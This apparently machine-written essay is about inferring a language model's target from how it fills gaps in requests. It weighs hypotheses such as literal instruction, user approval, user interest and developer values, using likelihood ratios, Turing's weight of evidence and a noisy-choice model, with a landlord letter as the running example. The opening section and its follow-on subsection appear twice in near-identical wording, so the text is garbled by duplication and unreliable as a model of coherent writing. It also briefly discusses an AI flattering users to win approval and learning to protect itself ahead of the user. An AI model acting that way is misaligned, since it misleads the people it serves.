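# Weighing rival hypotheses about what a language model serves by how it fills gaps in instructions

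## What is being inferred, and from which observations?

"Write to my landlord that I'm moving out" is an ordinary request to a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude that produces text in reply to text. The request gives a recipient and one fact. It leaves open the date of the move, the tone of the letter, how much notice the tenant has to give, and whether to mention the lease, as well as smaller matters such as the landlord's name, the length, and whether to ask about the deposit. A model that writes the letter has to settle all of these, even if only by leaving a blank for the tenant to fill in.

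Those choices matter because the user's words do not dictate them. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model that serves the user's words and a model that serves the user's welfare will both answer Paris. The two models could write the landlord letter somewhat differently, so an observer may learn something from the choices a model makes in it.

A *gap* is something an instruction leaves open that the reply must settle, such as length, tone, scope or which of two orders comes first. *Gap-filling* is what the model supplies to settle it. A letter that gives a move-out date thirty days away and a letter with a blank for the date fill the same gap in different ways. A *completion* is the model's whole reply or action, or the category to which a coder assigns it. For instance, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a program sort replies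 into seven categories, including clarification, refusal, hedging and answer attempt. Under that scheme, "When are you moving out?" is a clarification and a finished letter is an answer attempt. This coding makes replies countable but loses detail, because two finished letters with different dates fall in the same category.

The observations are requests paired with completions. From these we infer a target, meaning whom or what the model's behaviour serves. A *target hypothesis* is a claim about the target, stated precisely enough to give each possible completion a probability. The definition concerns the pattern in what the model does and does not require that the model want anything.

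### How often users leave things out

Incomplete instructions are common by every available count, though these counts rely on labels from language models. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 500 queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. A language model labelled more than 75% of the queries as underspecified, meaning that they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. It also labelled 75% as having more than one valid answer, with 288 queries having a finite number and 89 having infinitely many.

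*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) used GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five sets that researchers use to test models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. GPT-4o labelled most of the queries as open-ended and many as incomplete or subjective.

Neither study separates gaps that matter from gaps that hardly do. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) makes that separation, for 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations with chatbots. Its classifier labels a query "critical" if a good reply is difficult without the missing facts, "minor" if a good reply is possible anyway, and "sufficient" if the user has given everything important. The landlord request probably belongs under "minor", since a letter with a blank for the date is a perfectly good letter.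 "Should I move out?" would be critical. The paper calls underspecification common, and conjectures that novices leave out more than OpenAssistant's users, many of whom have practice in writing prompts. (Laban and colleagues also describe gaps as prevalent, but they cite this same study for it, so their statement adds no independent evidence.)

I would not rely on the exact figure of three quarters, because it depends on how the labelling model classified borderline cases.

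## What is being inferred, and from which observations?

Suppose a tenant asks a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to "write to my landlord that I'm moving out." The request gives a recipient and one fact. It leaves open the date of the move, the tone of the letter, how much notice the tenant has to give, and whether to mention the lease, along with smaller matters such as the landlord's name, the length, and whether to ask about the deposit. To write the letter, the model has to settle all of these somehow, if only by leaving a blank for the tenant to fill in.

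Those choices matter because the user's words do not dictate them. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model that serves the user's words and a model that serves the user's welfare will both answer Paris. The two could fill the gaps in the landlord letter differently, so an observer may learn something about what a model serves from how it fills them.

A *gap* is something an instruction leaves open that the reply must settle, such as length, tone, scope or which of two orders comes first. *Gap-filling* is what the model supplies to settle a gap. A letter that gives a move-out date thirty days away and a letter that leaves the date blank fill the same gap in different ways. A *completion* is the model's whole reply or action, or the category to which a coder assigns it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort replies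 into seven categories, including clarification, refusal, hedging and answer attempt. Under that scheme, "When are you moving out?" is a clarification and a finished letter is an answer attempt. Coding replies this way makes them countable but loses detail, since two finished letters with different dates fall into the same category.

The observations are requests paired with completions. An observer uses them to infer a target, meaning whom or what the model's behaviour serves. A *target hypothesis* is a claim about the target, stated precisely enough to give each possible completion a probability. The definition concerns the pattern in what the model does and doesn't require the model to want anything.

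### How often users leave things out

Several studies have found that incomplete instructions are common, though all of them relied on language models for labelling. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 500 queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. The labelling model marked more than 75% of the queries as underspecified, meaning they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. It also labelled 75% of the 500 queries as having more than one valid answer. Of these, 288 had a finite number of answers and 89 had infinitely many.

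For *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4o labelled 3,580 queries from five sets that researchers use to test models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. GPT-4o labelled most of the queries as open-ended, and many as incomplete or subjective.

Some gaps matter a great deal and others hardly at all. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) sorts 600 English queries on this basis, all from OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations with chatbots. Its classifier labels a gap critical if a good reply is difficult without the missing facts, and minor if a good reply is possible anyway. The landlord request probably has only minor gaps, since a letter with a blank for the date is a perfectly usable letter. "Should I move out?" would have critical ones. The paper calls underspecification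 common, and conjectures that novices leave out more than OpenAssistant's users, many of whom have practice in writing prompts. (Laban and colleagues also describe gaps as prevalent, but they cite this same study for it, so their statement is no independent confirmation.)

The figure of three quarters deserves only moderate trust because it depends on what the labelling model counted as a gap. If unspecified tone and length count, nearly every instruction has a gap.

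A gap in a prompt yields an observation we can use for inference even when it does the user no harm. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) makes a fair point that gaps trouble end users less than they trouble application developers. An end user writes a prompt once and is content with one satisfactory reply, whereas a developer's prompt, which can run to thousands of words, has to work in many situations.

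Models also tend to fill gaps when they could ask. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a second model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. One arithmetic problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", without saying how fast Jay makes snowballs or how many he needs. The 15 models tested often made assumptions in the early turns, offered a full solution too soon and then relied on it. They scored 65% on average, compared with 90% when they received the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues caution that their simulated conversations do not represent real ones, so the result is evidence about models, not users. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

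### Five hypotheses about the target

The candidates come from how models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it on conversations and on scores from a *grader*, the person or program that rates a model's outputs by marking or comparing them. Preference training or reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. After both stages, a model might have come to track any of several things that usually go together in a good reply.

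The *literal-instruction hypothesis* is that the model does what the words say and no more. Under this hypothesis, the letter to the landlord would be a line or two saying that the tenant is moving out, with no date, no reason and no mention of the deposit. The model has to choose a tone and a length even for this letter, so the hypothesis can only predict that it will keep gap-filling to a minimum.

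According to the *intended-meaning hypothesis*, the model does what the user meant by the words. A tenant who asks for such a letter most likely means to give notice, so the model writes a polite notice addressed to the landlord, with a place for the date the tenancy ends. It leaves out a complaint about the boiler because nothing suggests the tenant meant to make one.

The *approval hypothesis* holds that the model does what its judge will rate highly, so it is incomplete until someone specifies the judge. If the judge is the user, the model will write the letter that pleases the tenant on first reading, perhaps a short, warm one with no questions attached. If the judge is a training grader, the model will write the letter that the grader would have scored highly. The grader is not present when the tenant types the request and is not affected by the letter. A grader who rewarded replies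 for looking thorough would have trained a model towards long letters with a forwarding address and a paragraph on the deposit, whether or not tenants like them.

Under the *user-interest hypothesis*, the model does what is good for the user, whether or not the user asked for it or will like it. Here the model would treat the notice period as most important. It would tell the tenant to check the lease before sending anything, and would add a request for written confirmation, even if the tenant wanted two lines and found the advice annoying.

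Finally, the *developer-values hypothesis* is that the model does what its developer's published rules and values call for. We have to read those rules to know what the hypothesis implies for the landlord letter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, including when instructions are incomplete. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), the assistant should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Where the intent is unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions and assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person.

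The guidance is stricter when the model takes actions than when it only writes. If the user's goals are unclear in such cases, the assistant should be cautious and limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The approved reply lists the assistant's assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for confirmation before booking anything. By the same reasoning, a model may draft the landlord letter based on a guess if it states the guess, but it should check with the user before emailing the letter.

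A user who asks for code may not say whether they want an explanation or just something that runs. A model could in theory work this out from general principles, but OpenAI considers that impractical on the fly and bad for predictability, so it writes down defaults. These defaults are partly a published policy for filling gaps in instructions, which users and developers can override.

OpenAI has revised the text twice since, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new principles for teenage users and guidance on false premises, among other changes, but no change to the handling of incomplete instructions. Both revisions also included small edits that the summaries do not describe. In March 2026, OpenAI still presented underspecified instructions as part of the "chain of command", its framework for deciding which instructions apply.

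Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses the same problem by listing what the model should attend to. The first item is the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. The second is the final goals behind those desires. A user who asks for one bug fix wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. The third is background desiderata, which are standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. The last two are the user's autonomy and wellbeing. Claude should settle on the most plausible reading of what the user wants, taking all of these into account, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

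For the landlord letter, this suggests writing a usable draft and mentioning the notice period, just as Claude mentions the second bug, while leaving the decision to move to the tenant.

These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. OpenAI writes in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. How closely a model follows its document has to be measured, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI built for that purpose. So an observer can learn from the published guidance what the developer-values hypothesis predicts, but not whether the hypothesis is true.

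### Where the hypotheses overlap

The guidance also shows that the five hypotheses overlap. Anthropic's "immediate desires" are close to the user's intended meaning, and "wellbeing" is close to the user's interests. A model that faithfully followed the constitution would therefore often behave as the intended-meaning or user-interest hypothesis predicts. OpenAI similarly allows its assistant to push back politely against requests that conflict with the user's best interests. A reply that protects the tenant's deposit could come from a model that serves the tenant, or from one that serves rules which happen to favour the tenant.

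Training adds a less obvious overlap, between what a grader rates highly and what the constitution calls for. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. If a grader ranks replies by the constitution, the two differ only where the grader applies the text badly, for example by mistaking a letter that looks considerate for one that helps.

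The developers' stated aims exclude some of the hypotheses. Anthropic says that by helpfulness it does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", which rejects both the literal-instruction hypothesis and the approval hypothesis with the user as judge. OpenAI likewise does not want an assistant that says yes to everything. We want to use behaviour to find out whether training achieved these aims.

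### Why the target matters

The hypotheses predict the same behavior on a great many requests, so choosing between them matters only for the rest. Anthropic expects no fundamental conflict among its priorities for Claude in the vast majority of Claude's interactions, which are everyday coding, writing and analysis. But models that behave alike on such requests may behave differently on unusual ones.

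Suppose the tenant pastes in a lease that requires two months' notice and writes, "Tell him I'm out on Friday, and keep it short." A model that serves the literal words writes the short letter, and one that serves the user's approval probably does too. A model that serves the user's interests warns that the tenant may owe two months' rent. One that serves the intended meaning has to guess whether the tenant has read the clause. The published rules of both companies point towards raising the concern and then respecting the tenant's decision. Someone who had seen the model write a hundred ordinary notices, all courteous and complete, might still be unable to predict its response.

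Misreading an instruction can do more harm when a model can take actions. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." The user could throw away a poor draft, but may be unable to recover the files.

Anthropic offers a reason to think that the target affects behaviour far from the cases used in training. Suppose that developers teach a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model would learn a broader lesson, to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The company calls this its "present understanding" and supports it with a hypothetical example rather than an experiment, so it is a reason for concern but weak evidence. The example does illustrate the practical difficulty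 well. In most emotional conversations, a model devoted to the user's interests might also recommend professional help, so an observer who saw only those conversations could not tell whether the model had learned to serve the user or to cover itself.

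## How does a likelihood ratio measure evidence between two hypotheses?

Suppose the model answers the landlord request with a letter and a line advising the tenant to check the notice period in the lease. The user-interest hypothesis might give that completion a probability of 0.6, since the warning could save the tenant a month's rent. The approval hypothesis, with the user as judge, might give it only 0.2, since many tenants want only the letter. (These figures and the later ones about the landlord letter are made up.) A hypothesis's *likelihood* is the probability it gave to the observed completion, and the *likelihood ratio* is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. Here the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in favour of the user-interest hypothesis.

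A likelihood of 0.6 means a 60% chance of seeing the warning if the model serves the tenant's interests, not a 60% chance that the model serves those interests. The two likelihoods don't add up to 1, and they don't have to.

The *law of likelihood* connects the ratio to evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the law its name in 1965, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards argued for basing scientific inference on likelihoods in his book *Likelihood* (1972), and the statistician Richard Royall defended the law at length in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). Hacking, in his 1972 review of Edwards's book, called it the first systematic monograph by a scientist to advocate a third answer to the basic question of statistics, alongside the two popular ones. The blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes Royall's wording of the law from 2004. An observation x supports hypothesis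 A over hypothesis B if and only if A gave x a higher probability than B did, and the ratio

P(x | A) / P(x | B)

measures how strongly. P(x | A) stands for the probability of x if A is true. By this law, the warning about the lease supports the user-interest hypothesis over the approval hypothesis, with a strength of 3.

### From the ratio to a conclusion

To get from the ratio to a belief about the model, a reader also needs an opinion from before the letter arrived. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 9/10 is odds of 9 to 1. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) give the rule as

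posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

where the prior odds come before the observation and the posterior odds after it. When each hypothesis gives the observation one definite probability, the Bayes factor is just the likelihood ratio.

Two readers who accept the ratio of 3 and consider only these two hypotheses can still disagree about which is more likely. The first has no view about the model and starts at even odds, 1 to 1. After the letter, her odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75% that the model serves the tenant's interests. The second has seen many chatbots flatter people and starts at 1 to 9, or 10%. After the letter, his odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. He would need a combined ratio of 27 to get from his starting odds to 75%.

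### Adding evidence up

If two letters x and y are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of seeing both is P(x | A) × P(y | A) under A and P(x | B) × P(y | B) under B. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore the product of the two separate ratios. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the *weight of evidence*. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the weight of evidence from the pair is the sum of the weights from each letter.

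The mathematician Alan Turing used the idea during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant in 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing named the unit the *ban* because the codebreakers entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury. One ban is a ratio of 10, and a *deciban* is a tenth of a ban. Good thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive. His later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, lists ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10 and 20 as close to 3, 6, 9, 10 and 13 decibans.

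The lease warning is worth 4.8 decibans in favour of the user-interest hypothesis. Suppose a second tenant makes a similar request and gets a letter with no warning. The probability of that is 0.4 under the user-interest hypothesis and 0.8 under the approval hypothesis, a ratio of 1/2, or −3.0 decibans. Together, the two letters are worth 1.8 decibans, a ratio of 1.5. After both letters, the first reader's probability for the user-interest hypothesis is 60% and the second's is about 14%.

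The weights add like this only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. At a setting where the model always gives the same reply to the same request, ten copies of the warning amount to one observation. Treating them as ten independent observations would give a ratio of 59,049 instead of 3.

Dependence can also make simple addition understate the evidence. Suppose the user-interest hypothesis leaves open whether the model knows that tenants owe notice. A model that knows this warns the tenant 90% of the time, a model that doesn't warns 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely. One warning then has a probability of 0.5. Two warnings have a probability of 0.41, rather than the 0.25 they would have if independent, because the first suggests that the model knows. Against a rival hypothesis that gives each warning a probability of 0.2 independently, the correct ratio for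 the pair is 0.41 / 0.04, or about 10. Multiplying the two separate ratios of 2.5 gives only 6.25. Good notes that independence usually requires hypotheses with no such open parts. When there are open parts, scoring the second observation given the first produces weights that can be added.

An observer choosing which requests to try would like to know beforehand how much evidence a request is likely to produce. The *average weight per case* is the weight of evidence expected from one case if a given hypothesis is true. If hypothesis A gives the possible completions the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, hypothesis B gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, and A is true, then

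average weight per case = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

with one term for each possible completion. Statisticians also call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence from A to B. For the landlord letter there are two categories, warning and no warning. If the user-interest hypothesis is true, the average is 0.6 × 4.8 − 0.4 × 3.0, or about 1.7 decibans a letter in its favour. If the approval hypothesis is true, the average is about 1.5 decibans in favour of approval. The two figures differ because the true hypothesis determines how often each completion turns up.

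Turing used this average to evaluate the Banbury method in advance. He also pointed out that the average weight in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. It is zero only when the two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible outcome, as they would for a question about the capital of France. Single observations scatter widely around the average. In the example, the average is 1.7 decibans, but each letter gives either +4.8 or −3.0. Good recalls that the variance in the codebreaking work was disconcertingly large.

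Averaging the ratios themselves would be a mistake. If the approval hypothesis is true, one letter in five gives a ratio of 3 for the user-interest hypothesis and the other four give 1/2. The average ratio is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, which looks like no evidence either way, even though four letters in five favour the approval hypothesis. Turing found that, in general, the expected ratio in favour of a false hypothesis over the true one is 1.

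### How large is a large ratio?

Several statisticians have given verbal labels to ranges of the ratio. Royall uses benchmarks of 8 and 32, which he explains with two urns, one holding only white balls and the other half white and half black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, putting each one back before drawing the next. Each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. Kass and Raftery set their boundaries at 3, 20 and 150, adapting a scale by Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s.

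| Scale | Boundaries | Labels above each boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Royall | 8, 32 | fairly strong, strong |
| Kass and Raftery | 3, 20, 150 | positive, strong, very strong |
| Jeffreys, as condensed by Kass and Raftery | 3.2, 10, 100 | substantial, strong, decisive |

A ratio of 12 is "fairly strong" on Royall's scale, "positive" on Kass and Raftery's and "strong" on Jeffreys's. The boundaries are conventions, so no calculation can show which word is right. Kass and Raftery say Jeffreys's categories roughly describe scientific standards of evidence, and they recommend their own from experience. They also say the right standard may depend on the context, citing an argument that forensic evidence can be conclusive by itself in a criminal trial only if it leaves the odds of guilt at 1,000 to 1 or more. The single lease warning, with its ratio of 3, barely reaches the lowest boundary in the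 table.

A deeper worry is whether a ratio of 12 means the same thing in two different problems. Vieland (2016) traces it to Hacking, who questioned in his review of Edwards whether the size of the ratio has any fixed interpretation. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), the published version of her paper, agrees that this is a problem but argues that statisticians can solve it by calibrating the ratio.

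The likelihood ratio can also be read as the payoff on a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, as Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) do in *E-values as statistical evidence*. Suppose a sceptic about the approval hypothesis bets a dollar on a letter and receives $3 if it comes with a warning and 50 cents if it does not. If the approval hypothesis is true, he breaks even on average, by the same calculation that gave an average ratio of 1. If he starts with one dollar and bets everything he has on each new letter, his money always equals the combined likelihood ratio. A ratio of 150 means that he has turned $1 into $150 through bets that would make no profit on average if the approval hypothesis were true. This interpretation gives the ratio the same meaning in every problem, but readers still have to decide how large a payoff counts as strong evidence.

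### Both hypotheses can predict badly

Suppose the model replies to the landlord request with a sonnet. The probability of a sonnet might be 1 in 10,000 under the literal-instruction hypothesis and 1 in 1,000 under the approval hypothesis, because a few tenants would be charmed by one. The likelihood ratio is then 10 in favour of approval. But both hypotheses predicted an ordinary letter, and reporting only the ratio would hide how poorly they both predicted the model's reply.

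Low probabilities alone don't indicate a problem. The exact wording of any letter is extremely improbable under every hypothesis because there are so many ways to word a letter. Good makes a similar point about legal evidence, where the probability of the exact facts can be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ whether or not the accused is guilty. The sonnet is a problem because both hypotheses assign nearly all their probability to a different kind of completion.

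The likelihood ratio measures only how well one hypothesis predicted the observations compared with the other. Kass and Raftery show that its logarithm equals the difference between the two hypotheses' prediction scores. Each score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a hypothesis gave to the observations as they came in. Two hypotheses can have very different scores even when both predict poorly, so the one with the higher score need not be true, or even close to true.

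### Whether to stop at the ratio

Likelihoodists think the analysis of evidence should end with the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as a family of views on which a statistician should only assess whether evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Royall separates three questions: how to interpret the observations as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. The ratio is enough to answer the first, but the other two need prior probabilities or a view of what is at stake, and Royall does not think one person's priors belong in a public report of the evidence. This view is appealing because it lets the two readers of the landlord letter publish the ratio of 3 together and leave out their disagreement about chatbots.

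Bayesians reply that people collect evidence in order to decide what to believe, and that the ratio alone can make silly hypotheses look impressive. For example, the hypothesis that the model was bound to produce exactly the letter it did gives that letter a probability of 1, and so beats every sensible hypothesis by an enormous ratio. A Bayesian gives this hypothesis a tiny prior probability, because someone could have made up an equally successful one for any other letter. A likelihoodist has to grant that the letter favours the hypothesis over its rivals, and then add that this is not a reason to believe it. Royall accepts that consequence. His position is consistent, but it leaves readers to decide for themselves what to believe, which is what matters most here.

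The two camps also disagree about hypotheses that leave some details unspecified. When the user-interest hypothesis left open whether the model knew about notice periods, the calculation gave each possibility a weight of one half. Those weights are prior probabilities. Bayesians accept this, and Kass and Raftery define the Bayes factor as an average over such possibilities. Strict likelihoodists object that the result is no longer objective.

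This objection has less force for claims about language models than for dice. If a loaded die shows a six one time in three, everybody agrees that a six favours it over a fair die by 2 to 1. But someone has to judge or estimate the probability that a model serving the tenant's interests would mention the lease, so the likelihoods for target hypotheses may depend on opinion as much as the priors do. Good suggests that judging the ratio directly can be easier than judging the two probabilities separately, but it still requires judgement.

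The wider dispute over how to measure evidence is still open. Chugg and colleagues collect 21 properties that different schools have wanted from a measure of evidence, and remark that no single measure has satisfied everyone. The disagreement matters little here, because an observer can report the ratio, explain where the likelihoods came from and, for readers who aren't likelihoodists, show what posterior follows from a few different priors.

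### The ace of spades

Branden Fitelson (2007) objected to the law of likelihood itself in *Likelihoodism, Bayesianism, and Relational Confirmation*. Suppose someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack and reports that it is a spade. One hypothesis is that the card is the ace of spades, and the other is that it is black. The report has a probability of 1 if the card is the ace of spades, and 1/2 if the card is black, since half the black cards are spades. By the law, the report therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black card" by 2 to 1. But the report proves that the card is black, while the chance that it is the ace of spades is only 1 in 13.

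The arithmetic is correct. The report raises the probability of the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/13, a factor of four, and the probability of a black card from 1/2 to 1, a factor of two. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the ratio of 2. Fitelson objects to the word "favours", because most people would not say that a report favours a hypothesis that is still unlikely over one it has just made certain.

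A Bayesian can avoid the result by scoring each hypothesis against its own negation, which is how Good first defines weight of evidence. If the card is not the ace of spades, 12 of the remaining 51 cards are spades, so the report supports the ace by a ratio of 51/12, or 4.25. If the card is not black, it cannot be a spade, so the report supports "black" by an infinite ratio. "Black" now ranks above the ace, as people expect. This method requires a definite probability of the observation given each negation, which is easy to calculate for a pack of cards. But "The model does not serve the user's interests" covers every other target a model might have, so the probability it gives to a lease warning depends on how likely each of those targets was beforehand.

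Likelihoodists can reply that the law should apply only to hypotheses that exclude one another. The ace of spades is a black card, so the two were never rivals. A proper rival would be "a black card other than the ace of spades". Of the 25 cards that fit this hypothesis, 12 are spades, so the probability of the report under it is 12/25, and the ratio is still about 2 to 1 in favour of the ace. This time the result is reasonable, because the odds on the ace against the other black cards have risen from 1:25 to only 1:12, so the ace is still the less likely of the two. However, researchers often want to compare a general theory with a special case of it, and under this restriction they would first have to restate the general theory to exclude the special case.

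Hypotheses about what a model serves overlap when people state them loosely, so that the same reply can fit both. Suppose the developer's rules allow the model to write either a short notice or one with a remark about the lease, and a tenant is clearly asking for the short one. The short notice might have a probability of 0.8 under the intended-meaning hypothesis and 0.4 under the developer-values hypothesis, where the probability is spread over both permitted replies. If the model writes the short notice, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of intended meaning. That doesn't mean the model is probably ignoring its developer's rules, because the short notice fully complies with them.

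There are two ways to set up a fair comparison. One is to restate the hypotheses as rivals, so that when the rules conflict with what the user meant, the model follows the user's meaning under the first hypothesis and the rules under the second. Only requests with such a conflict can then distinguish the two. The other way is to treat each hypothesis as just the set of probabilities it assigns. Two different sets cannot both be the exact probabilities of the same model's replies, so the hypotheses exclude each other. This supports a narrower claim, that 0.8 was a better forecast of the short notice than 0.4. To conclude more about the developer's rules, an observer has to show that no other reasonable reading of them would have given the short notice a higher probability.

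## How does a hypothesis about a target become a prediction?

As it stands, the hypothesis "the model serves the user's interests" gives no probability to any reply, so nobody can work out its likelihood. Once a reply arrives, someone who believes the hypothesis can explain it either way. A warning about the notice period might save the tenant money, and a letter without one might spare the tenant a distraction in a busy week.

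Supporters of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent designed complex features of living things, argue that such features would be very improbable if they had evolved. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober replies that the argument fails unless somebody also says how probable the features would be if a designer had made them, and on that question he finds "a great silence". Answering it would require saying what the designer wanted and was able to build. To predict replies, a target hypothesis likewise needs a value for each possible reply and an account of how the model gets from values to replies.

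### The noisy-choice model

From here on, x stands for the request and c for the completion. U_H(c, x) is the value that hypothesis H puts on reply c to request x. For the landlord request, take four types of reply:

- A: a bare letter
- B: a letter with blanks to fill in
- C: a polished letter with praise for the user
- D: a letter with an unrequested warning about notice

Under the user-interest hypothesis, a reply's value is how much it helps the tenant. Suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 1 because the blanks remind the tenant to give a date, C is worth 0 because praise has no practical use, and D is worth 2 because it could save a month's rent.

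If the model always gave the most valuable reply, D would have a probability of 1 and a single bare letter would refute the hypothesis. That is too strict, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A more forgiving rule makes valuable replies more probable without making them certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the standard one to model how people choose. The probability of an option is proportional to

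exp(b × value)

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to a power, and b measures how consistently the chooser acts on the values. If b is 0, all the options are equally likely. As b grows, the probability shifts towards the best option, until the choice is , as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) puts it, deterministic. If b is 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, each extra point of value triples the weight of a reply. The four letters then have weights of 1, 3, 1 and 9, which add up to 14, and the warning has a probability of 9/14, or 0.64.

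Other rules would also favour better options. Jeon and colleagues defend the exponential rule by assuming we know only that the chooser comes within some distance of the best option on average. Of the distributions that fit this description, the exponential one is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. In random-utility models, a common alternative, the chooser picks the best option after each option's value is randomly shifted up or down. The two approaches can give different probabilities, so choosing between them is also an assumption.

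A language model also has habits of style. Its letters will probably open with "Dear" whether it serves the tenant or the tenant's applause. Let P0(c | x) be the probability that habit alone gives to reply c. The full noisy-choice formula is

P(c | x, H) = P0(c | x) × exp(b × U_H(c, x)) / Z

where Z is the total of the top line over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With invented figures for habit, and b still at 1.1, the calculation for the user-interest hypothesis goes as follows.

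| Reply | Habit, P0 | Value, U | Multiplier, exp(bU) | Habit × multiplier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare letter | .30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | .10 |
| B: blanks to fill | .40 | 1 | 3 | 1.20 | .40 |
| C: polish and praise | .15 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | .05 |
| D: warning | .15 | 2 | 9 | 1.35 | .45 |

The warning now has a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.64, because this model seldom writes warnings out of habit.

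Reinforcement learning gives us a reason to expect this form from a trained model. Developers often reward a model for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal result is the starting model's probability for each text, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant. Our b is therefore 1/β. Without the penalty, the ideal result would put all the probability on the highest-scoring text, as if b were infinite. Real training falls short of the ideal because common algorithms only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

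The derivation covers only the hypothesis that the target is the training grader's approval, and only for requests like those in training. For the other hypotheses, the formula is a convenient assumption. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a more general argument from earlier work, in which an agent weighs gains in value against the effort of moving away from its initial probabilities. This leads to the same form, but nobody has shown that language models make this trade-off.

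### What the formula takes care of, and what it doesn't

When two hypotheses share the same habits, P0 for the observed reply cancels out of their likelihood ratio, so an observer doesn't need to know how improbable the exact wording of a letter was. The habits still affect the two values of Z.

The habit term also makes the prediction less sensitive to how replies are sorted into types. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a weakness of the formula without it. If someone can go around an obstacle to the left or to the right, and both ways are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the analyst lists three slightly different routes on the right, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although nothing about the choice has changed. Splitting "warning" into a warning before the letter and a warning after it would inflate the probability of a warning in the same way. With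 habits included, the two subtypes share the original 0.15, and if they have the same value, their combined probability stays at 0.45.

The scale of the values is arbitrary, because doubling every value and halving b gives the same predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mouse that can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the b that fits best is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If getting the cheese were worth +2 and missing it −2, the best b would be half that, and the predictions would be the same. So a b estimated with one set of values can't be used with another.

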